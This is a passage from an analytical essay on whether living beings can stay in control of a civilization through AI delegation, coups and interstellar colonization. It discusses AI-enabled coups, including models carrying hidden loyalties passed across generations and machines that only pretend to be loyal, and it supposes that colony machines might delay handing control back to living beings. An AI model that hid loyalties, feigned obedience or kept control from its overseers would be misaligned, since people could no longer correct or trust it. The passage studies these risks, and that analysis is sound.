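Audits can reverse this. If auditors catch and dismiss a share d of the delegators in each round, the ratio is multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − d), so it falls if d is above one sixth. If they also wrongly dismiss 5% of the careful officials, they have to catch about 21% of the delegators. These are modest targets for a government that wants to meet them.

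An independent power could run the same audits, but its rivals would gain on it while its officials worked slowly. A singleton would lose only some output. Its leaders could also decide what ministries compete for, rewarding them for decisions that people understood rather than for the number of proposals. This is an advantage of the singleton, because no power in a divided civilization can change the rules of the competition by itself.

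Leaders would have to want to use the audits, however, and the officials being audited may be able to block them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and favouring relatives. Local governments had begun to abandon it by 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was used to monitor. The auditors might also need machines to keep up with the machines they were checking, and would then be tempted in the same way to approve whatever their own machines reported.

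The singleton's control over the rules helps less in contests for its highest office, because the winner gets to write the rules. A faction that lets machines run its campaign without waiting for human approval may beat one that doesn't, and would then govern everyone. Politicians might promise to restore human oversight after the election, but their successors would have the same reason to drop it before the next one.

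Some governments already want to delegate much of their work to AI. Gunitsky reports that in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to hand half of the federal government's work to AI agents within two years. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. Foreign rivalry may explain part of this, but rulers also want cheaper and more obedient officials, and a singleton's rulers would want them too.

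### How bodies suppress cancer

An animal's body faces a similar problem. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and cancer develops when a cell escapes the limits on its growth and multiplies at the expense of the rest. Bodies have several defences against this.

All of a body's cells descend from one fertilized egg, so they carry nearly the same genes. Only eggs and sperm pass those genes on, and a tumour usually dies with its host, so cells ordinarily gain nothing lasting by competing with each other. Cells repair most damage to their DNA. If the damage is serious, a gene called TP53 helps stop the cell from dividing or makes it kill itself. Most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and the immune system destroys some abnormal ones. A cell generally has to escape several of these controls before it becomes dangerous.

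These defences stop nearly every potential cancer, but the body has so many cells that they still fail quite often. Worldwide, about one person in five develops cancer and about one in ten dies of it. Spread evenly over 75 years, a one-in-ten risk of death is about 0.14% a year. A singleton with that annual risk of being brought down by its own members would have a half-life of about 490 years.

Larger bodies are not necessarily more vulnerable to cancer. Elephants have far more cells than people, yet a study of captive elephants estimated that fewer than 5% died of cancer. They have about 20 copies of the tumor-suppressing gene TP53, while humans have one copy from each parent. A singleton that governed more people could similarly offset the added risk with more checks, as long as the checks worked independently.

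The comparison is too favourable to a singleton in one respect. Evolution improved these defences over hundreds of millions of years, because animals with weak ones left fewer offspring. A singleton would not have been through this selection, and no better-designed rival would replace it if its defences failed. In the dialogue *A Brief Chat on World Government*, one speaker argues that cells cooperate only because of external competition, so governments without foreign rivals would accumulate corruption. The other replies that cells were surviving well alone, and that groups of cells reproduced more successfully. That reply explains how bodies arose, but it gives no reason to expect a government without rivals to maintain its defences.

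A ministry also has more to gain from a takeover than a cancer cell does, because it would then govern the singleton, whereas a tumour that takes over its host usually dies soon afterwards. The closest biological parallel to such a ministry is a contagious cancer in dogs, which spreads through mating and has outlived the animal it started in by thousands of years.

### Coups with machines in place of soldiers

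A faction that seized the world authority by force wouldn't have to win promotions or elections. Today it would need soldiers. Soldiers in established democracies rarely join coups, because they are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person seize a country without any human supporters.

The most open method is to replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey a single leader. A head of state who is legally commander-in-chief could demand this without seeming to plan a coup. Machines could also be secretly loyal to someone else. The head of an AI company could order the company's AI systems to hide such a loyalty in the next generation of models, which would then hide it in the one after that. By the time an army bought and tested the models, the loyalty might be several generations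 old. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's at designing weapons or breaking into computers. They could hack an army's robots or secretly build their own. They might not need many, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines personal guesses with a simple model that uses more guesses. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice and stop it. A singleton's government could still stop a company,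 but no higher or foreign government could stop the singleton's head.

Some critics think such takeovers are harder than they look. Gunitsky, whose essay draws on an article written with Bruce Schneier, argues that an autocrat who automates the state comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it. He calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who installed and removed emperors. They could delay a warning or make a camera network fail at a useful moment, and the ruler might never know. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also see inherent weaknesses in automated repression. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) adds that activists can use AI to organize and to expose corruption. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that AI systems acting on their own could overthrow governments by force.

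Gunitsky's objection is strong for now, but it depends on machines continuing to need human engineers. If the machines learned to maintain and improve themselves, the praetorians would lose their power along with everyone else. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that officials could lose their ability to resist rulers even sooner, because rulers could use AI to find those who leak, stall or refuse to cooperate.

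A singleton would have some advantages in preventing a coup. Forethought expects military competition to push armies into deploying machines before they are safe. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could take its time or keep a small army of humans. It could also follow Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several suppliers and let nobody command enough of it to seize power. But a singleton that had won a race to automate would start with an automated army, and its leader would have to agree to give up command of part of it.

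Biological beings would remain in control after a successful coup as long as its leaders could overrule their machines. But Forethought suggests that coup leaders might use AI to pursue their goals indefinitely. After the last leader died, the machines would still be following the leaders' orders, with none of them left to change those orders. Biological control could end much sooner if the machines had only pretended to be loyal.

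### A tyranny that nobody can leave

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the danger of permanent tyranny is a strong reason against having a world government. On Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make this one more likely.

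Past totalitarian regimes were short-lived. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan notes that Hitler intended his empire to last a thousand years, but it lasted less than thirteen before losing a war. China's regime began to relax after Mao Zedong died and Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are inherently fragile or the world was lucky. He thinks that their survival depends mainly on succession, and that succession is hard to manage while freer countries exist, because future leaders see how people live there. A singleton would have no enemy to defeat it and no freer neighbour for its next leader to learn from. Machines that enforced the founders' wishes, or a ruler who never aged, would remove the problem of succession.

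Caplan admits that his 5% figure is a guess. It is the chance that a totalitarian government will arise, rule the world and then last. By the earlier formula, even a fifty-fifty chance of lasting a thousand years requires an annual risk of collapse of only 0.07%, about a sixth of the rate for Arbesman's empires. But once a singleton exists, the least likely of these steps may already have happened, so the chance that it ends in lasting tyranny could be much higher than 5%.

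Even a singleton that isn't a tyranny could make a terrible mistake. Bostrom says that if one goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". In a divided world, a state with a ruinous policy may fall behind, and others may invade it. Its people can emigrate, or copy technology and reforms from more successful places. None of this can happen under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute makes a similar case against world government, and adds that voters, who already know little about national policy, would know even less about a world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about a world government that avoids decay and is very effective at pursuing bad values.

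Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies and regional diversity. People could then compare schools, taxes and forms of government, and move to places they preferred. Assadi likewise allows for deliberate competition within a future humanity has chosen, as when businesses compete for customers under a government's laws. A commenter on Hanson's essay about decay proposed that the central body deal with planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave almost everything else to smaller units.

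This would correct many mistakes, but not those in the central rules. If every region had to keep living beings in charge, no one could observe what happened in a region that didn't. The regions would also have to be strong enough to resist a bad central government but too weak to break away and automate. A central force that could defeat any one region, but not most of them together, might satisfy both conditions. A large enough group of regions could then overthrow the central government, which would make this arrangement less secure than the singletons in *AGI and Lock-in* but give people who fear tyranny good reason to prefer it.

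### Why a singleton is not enough

A singleton is therefore not sufficient to keep living beings in charge, even if it is necessary. Its rulers could hand over power by choice, lose it to a coup, or delegate so much that they no longer understood what they were approving. The singleton could survive any of these. To prevent them, it would need leaders who wanted living beings to keep making the highest decisions, audits that its ministries couldn't block, and an army that no single person could command.

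Greater durability would help little if these protections were weak. Suppose the annual risk of collapse is 0.01% and the annual risk of an irreversible handover to machines is 0.1%. The combined risk gives a half-life of about 630 years, and a handover comes before a collapse about 91% of the time. Eliminating the risk of collapse would raise the half-life only to about 690 years, while cutting the risk of a handover to 0.01% instead would raise it to about 3,500 years.

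If a singleton collapsed, living beings might still govern some of the countries that emerged from it, though those countries would have to compete with the rest. But if machines took over a singleton that worked perfectly, living beings would no longer govern any country from which they could try to win back control.

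## Repeating the test for a civilization spread over many stars

A civilization that has united on one planet can divide again when it spreads to other stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so a colony 25 light years away waits at least 50 years for an answer to any question it sends home. For a person, that is longer than most careers. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience the wait as 50,000 years, about ten times as long as people have had writing.

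A message to Neptune and back takes about eight hours, which a mind that fast would experience as most of a year, so one government could perhaps hold the Solar System together as Rome held the Mediterranean. Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, compares delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. This understates the delay between stars, since Roman orders usually took weeks or months, and the comparison fits only colonies whose rulers think at human speed.

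News from a colony 25 light years away also takes at least 25 years to arrive. If the colony automated its government and then grew five percentage points a year faster than home, its size relative to home would grow 3.5-fold before anyone at home heard about the automation. Inspections could hardly keep such a colony to an agreement. A singleton that had kept living beings in charge because it had no rivals could therefore create rivals by founding colonies.

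### Selection at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how independent colonies would compete. His colonists send out "seeds", craft that carry enough to start a colony. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star with its planets, grows there and launches more seeds. He assumes that:

- colonists want different things, or come to want different things;
- each colony is free to act on its own wishes;
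- nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first to arrive keeps it;
- technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same technology;
- the process lasts long enough for selection to sort the colonists.

Let R be the resources that a colony can spend on seeds after growing for s years, C the cost of each seed, and A the number it must launch for one to survive a journey of x light years. On average, the number of its seeds that survive the journey is

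G = R / (C × A)

If seeds fly at speed v, each generation takes s + x/v years, and the frontier advances at

speed = x / (s + x/v)

When G is above one, colonists can lose more seeds and still keep spreading. Those who launch a little earlier or aim a little farther leave fewer descendants, but they reach the empty oases first. This continues until G falls to one at the very front, where only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony. Colonists who would rather use their resources for something else fall behind.

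Suppose a colony waits 200 years and then launches 100 seeds at half the speed of light towards stars 20 light years away. Ten survive, and the frontier advances at 8.3% of light speed. Rivals wait only 150 years, by which time they can build just ten seeds, and one survives. Their frontier advances at 10.5% of light speed, so after 10,000 years they are about 220 light years ahead.

Slow rulers would do badly in this race, because the first to arrive at each new star takes everything. One year of debate before each launch would slow the faster frontier by only 0.5%. But after about 3,800 light years, these rulers would be a whole generation of stars behind rivals who didn't debate, and would find the next stars taken. A growing economy, by contrast, can tolerate a small handicap for a very long time.

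The first craft to reach a new star probably wouldn't carry living beings. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson expects colonizing "seeds" between a grain of pollen and a battleship in size, and rules out giant starships with human crews. People might arrive later, or machines might build them at the destination from stored information. Machines would therefore run each colony first, and living beings would take charge only if the machines let them.

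Competitive pressure is weaker behind the frontier. Colonists who want only to catch up would strip the best resources and leave. But a colony could leave a few settlers behind and lose very little ground in the race. Hanson assumes that a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to conquer it, so those settlers could hold their star indefinitely and spread to deserted ones nearby. What they did there would depend on fairly arbitrary choices by the frontier colonists who left them.

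This means living beings could rule without a singleton. A strong defensive advantage, one of Assadi's three conditions, would protect them once they had a star of their own. Cheap long-range weapons would weaken that protection, since an enemy that couldn't capture an oasis might still destroy it. Hanson claims only that his account has at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

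### Stopping the first ship

Home has the most power over its colonists at the beginning, while technology near Earth is still improving, because later and better ships can overtake a disobedient colony. If rebels leave at half the speed of light and police follow ten years later at 60%, the police catch up 50 years after they set out, but they never catch up if both have the same top speed. Hanson concludes that once growth and innovation at home slow down, enough varied colonists could get far enough away that no threat or reward from home would affect them.

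A government that wants to keep control therefore has a reason to stop the first ship. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a strong world government would ban or tightly limit colonization. By then the government might be managing economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values, and a single colony that escaped and kept expanding would be enough to undo all of this.

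The risk that at least one colony will break away grows with the number of colonies. If each has a 0.1% chance of doing so per century, the risk is about 1% per century with ten colonies and 63% with a thousand. Home could send a governor with a garrison, but a reader of Hanson's essay pointed out that replacements and supplies would take generations to arrive. The governor would have little reason to obey. Machines might be more loyal, but home would then depend on machines that it couldn't correct for decades.

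Hanson's *Our Likely Future Filter* is about what might stop a civilization from becoming visible across space. He thinks the most likely obstacle still ahead of humanity is a stable world government that blocks colonization. He considers permanent control of distant colonies "pretty unlikely" because it would be so hard. Free colonies might restore healthy competition between cultures, but Earth might soon have to defend itself against their descendants.

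A ban would have to last a very long time. Hanson estimates that Earth can support advanced life for about another half billion years. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, its annual risk of failure would have to be about one in 700 million, far below even the lowest figure in the earlier estimates for a singleton on one planet. Another reader noted that thousands of people a year had escaped from North Korea despite strict limits on emigration. Smuggling out a starship should be harder than crossing a river, but a seed might be easier to hide because it could be as small as a grain of pollen.

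### Colonies that can never answer

Waiting longer for signals won't always work between galaxies, because the universe's accelerating expansion eventually carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of any signal. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how this would affect a civilization that kept spreading in every direction.

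Light that leaves today can reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.6 billion light years away. Olson treats this distance as a budget. If colonists travel at speed v, measured as a fraction of light speed, a journey of distance D uses D/v of the budget. Each message between the colony and home then uses another D. If n messages can cross one after another, starting with the colony's own,

D/v + nD = 16.6 billion light years

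At least n messages are possible in a fraction 1/(1 + vn)³ of the civilization's final volume. The table gives this fraction for n = 1 and n = 2.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Volume that can signal home | Volume that can also receive a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Nearly 100% | 12.5% | 3.7% |

If a civilization expands faster than about 26% of light speed, most of the volume it finally occupies can never send a message home. The last column matters more for biological control, because rulers at home can overturn a colony's decision only if they hear of it and their answer can reach the colony. Expanding more slowly would leave fewer colonies out of contact, but it wouldn't bring more galaxies into contact with home.

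Gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together, so this limit would never cut Earth off from them. Earth could exchange about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside that group, about six million light years away, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away. But delays of millions of years would make government from Earth meaningless long before the limit applied.

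The most distant colonies would also be harmless to home, because a warship can't cross a gap that light can't. Olson notes that a ruler who cared only about home would have no reason to settle places too far away to send anything back. But if the colonists in each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next, expansion would continue however much their values had changed.

### Sending instructions instead of rulers

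Carl Shulman answered Hanson's frontier model in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could spread almost exactly as fast by postponing the happy lives until their probes had reached the last accessible galaxies.

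A probe would already need an enormous store of information about navigation and manufacturing. Instructions to build good lives later might add a billionth to that store. Since data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts over 10 billion light years. Random differences in the spacing of stars would affect their progress far more.

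Cosmic expansion puts all but a finite region out of reach, so the race ends while this handicap has left the Eudaimonians only a tiny distance behind. In an endless universe, the gap would eventually be decisive, reaching a trillion light years after a trillion trillion light years of travel. The instructions should also survive the journey if the probes keep comparing and repairing their copies.

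Shulman's argument applies the strategy-stealing argument to space, and it too concerns values. During the race, the probes would choose the targets, build the industries and decide when to stop expanding. No living being would be near enough to overrule them. If the probes then created billions of happy people and kept governing them, they would have carried out the Eudaimonians' wishes perfectly under full automation.

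Shulman also allows for probes that obey orders sent after them. Light travels faster than any probe, so people at home could deliberate for a million years and still get their orders to nearly every colony. But in a fast expansion, they could never learn what the machines in most of the settled volume had done with those orders, so they couldn't correct mistakes there.

The instructions might instead require the machines to raise living beings at each star and then obey them. This would be no slower than Shulman's version and could put living beings in charge across a galaxy. But nobody outside a star system could check that the handover had happened there. Machines that had run the system for centuries might have reasons to delay the handover, and a defective copy could keep control.

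In the comments, Hanson accepted much of the argument. He wrote that colonists who controlled a large share of the initial frontier could control a large share of the resources left at the end, if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else and waited until an oasis was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He warned that this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe isn't the same problem as finding a human with that much patience. If so, success in the race would be another reason to leave the decisions to machines.

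Another commenter doubted that anyone would pay to include such instructions, since whoever launched the probe would gain nothing from them. The reply was that launching the first seeds would take huge resources, and that few people would support a project to build Locusts. After Carlsmith's 2025 talk on whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones, one commenter guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value, and thought serious safeguards would be necessary if combat in space didn't favour the defender enough.

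### The case for staying compact

Ćirković doubts that advanced civilizations would join such a race. In *Against the Empire*, he contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading, with a "city-state", which stays in its own planetary system, or perhaps a few neighbouring ones, and uses its resources more efficiently. A city-state could still watch the galaxy through tiny probes, as Greek cities kept agents abroad, and bring resources home without founding colonies.

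Several of Ćirković's arguments against spreading out are about efficiency. Distant parts of a civilization can't think together, because messages between them are slow, limited and noisy. Local resources would also last longer than people assume. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much. Spreading out would bring little benefit to a civilization that could live off its own star for so long, and it would require military resources to deal with rival colonizers.

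He also argues that governments with large forces for conquest and colonization could turn them on their own citizens. As astronomical evidence, he notes that nobody has found a galactic empire, although the typical Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. An efficient city-state would waste little energy and be hard to detect. This is weak evidence for his view, because we would also expect to find no empire if intelligent life were very rare. Hanson's model could explain the absence too, since frontier colonists might have passed through long ago and left most resources untouched.

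Ćirković's compact civilizations are postbiological, and he expects them to stay small partly because they have lost the biological drive to spread. Biological rulers would presumably still have that drive, so by this argument they would have more reason to expand than machines would. They might still stay small if they cared more about keeping control than about growing.

Ćirković's argument also has to hold for nearly every civilization, because if 999 in a thousand stay at home and one spreads, that one can end up with most of the stars. He mentions the possibility that efficient city-states would contain such an empire, but they would have to notice it early and be willing to act beyond their own borders.

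### War between colonies

The philosopher Émile Torres expects space colonization to lead to wars that no one can police. In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Torres argues that colonists would diverge as they evolved, altered their bodies and minds with technology, and developed separate cultures. They might eventually be unable to understand one another, or even to tell whether the others were conscious. Each colony would arm itself out of fear, and this would frighten its neighbours into doing the same.

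On Earth, a government can break this cycle by protecting people from each other, but Torres thinks no government could do so between the stars. Gliese 581, for instance, is about 20 light years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 82 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to get back. Torres argues that deterrence would fail too, because a civilization with billions of possible enemies might not know whom to punish, and some weapons might leave it unable to retaliate. Fearful colonies would then have reason to strike first.

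Torres concludes that people should delay colonization for as long as possible. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher points out that the argument shows only that a catastrophic war would remain possible. He thinks isolation would make such a war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about. He asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing.

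In a 2018 reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that the defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies, information and the ability to concentrate their forces. They could also destroy whatever an invader had come to steal, and the invader could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. A movement that wanted to spread its beliefs would do better to send messages than armies. Ćirković also considers weapons that could destroy a galaxy. He calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as would be released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 stars like the Sun.

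His argument is more persuasive about attacks motivated by plunder than about those motivated by fear. An enemy that wanted only to remove a threat wouldn't care if its victim's resources were lost. The time available to respond would depend on the weapon's speed. If someone 20 light years away launched a projectile at half the speed of light, the target could see the launch 20 years before the impact, which would give even a slow parliament time to respond. At 99% of light speed, the warning would shrink to about 74 days. A laser beam would arrive without warning. Living rulers could survive an attack at half the speed of light, but they would probably have to automate their defences against the faster weapons.

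*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) agrees with Torres about the danger. It argues that destructive power will eventually exceed any defence and that, with so many independent systems, someone will use it. If 100 million systems each had a one-in-a-billion annual chance of starting a galaxy-wide disaster, the combined risk would be about 10% a year. The argument depends on such a disaster being possible, which remains very uncertain. One candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The essay gives it a 50% chance of being possible.

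The essay's remedy is a system of government that travels with the settlers or ahead of them, watches everything relevant, and can't be overthrown. It would probably have to consist of coordinated superintelligent machines, each able to act without waiting for the rest. That could be a singleton spread over many stars, but it has the same weakness as treaty bots. Either the machines have the final say everywhere, or any star system that can switch off its machines can bring back the danger.

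Ćirković objects to this kind of control on principle. He argues that the diversity Torres fears would also grow among people who stayed on Earth, so suppressing it would mean repression there too. In a footnote he suggests that all realistic singletons might be repugnant for this reason. Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* inspired Torres. Crawford's reply to it, *Brightening the Skies*, proposes a milder option, federal government for Earth and eventually for other planets. That seems feasible within the Solar System, where an appeal to the central government takes only hours.

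### Meeting another civilization

A civilization that banned colonies could still meet a rival that arose elsewhere. Hanson expects that in roughly a billion years humanity's descendants, if they survive, will meet a civilization that expands aggressively. He admits that a society that had forbidden its own expansion would be at a great disadvantage, but doubts that such a distant danger would outweigh more immediate concerns. By his estimate, Earth will no longer support advanced life by then, so a civilization that never left might not survive until the meeting.

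An earlier encounter could be very unequal. A civilization expanding at a tenth of light speed could reach all of the Milky Way's more than 100 billion stars in a million years, while a singleton that had stayed at home would have only one. The singleton's defences might also never have faced a real enemy. Ćirković argues against Torres that if colonization does produce aggressive powers with terrible weapons, people who stay on Earth will be an easy target for another civilization's colonists.

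The newcomers couldn't bring 100 billion stars' worth of resources to one battle, however. Their first probes would have only what they carried or gathered nearby, and if defence is as strong as Hanson and Ćirković expect, going around an inhabited system might take fewer resources than conquering it. Biological rulers could then keep their home as an enclave. Ćirković considers a friendlier version, in which humanity survives in a sort of nature reserve. The inhabitants' safety would still depend partly on what their neighbours wanted.

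The small civilization could try to prepare by gathering resources from other stars. Olson quotes Bostrom's argument that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would have reason to do this, partly to build stronger fortifications. A biologically governed civilization could send machines to do the work, but machines sent far enough to make a difference would be too far away to supervise. If their aims changed, they could become rivals to the civilization that sent them.

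### Small and biological, or widespread and automated

If living beings can stay in charge only under a singleton, and a singleton that waits for living rulers to decide can't hold together across many stars, then we should expect biologically governed civilizations to be small and widespread ones to be automated. A small civilization might occupy a single planetary system, or a few neighboring ones whose colonists accepted long delays. A widespread one might still carry out the wishes of its biological founders, but its machines would make the decisions.

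This prediction would be undermined if defending a star were much easier than attacking one. Biological beings could then govern each star independently, without needing to match their neighbours' speed. Such a civilization could grow large if the machines at its frontier reliably handed each new star over to biological beings and moved on. Finding one would show that biological beings can stay in charge at that scale without a single authority.

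Astronomers would probably find an automated civilization first, even if biological ones were more common. Suppose a thousand biologically governed civilizations each occupy one planetary system, and a single automated one occupies a million. Machines would govern 99.9% of inhabited systems. Dick's estimate that only one technological civilization in a million is still biological could therefore be far too low as a share of civilizations but about right as a share of the inhabited systems astronomers might observe.
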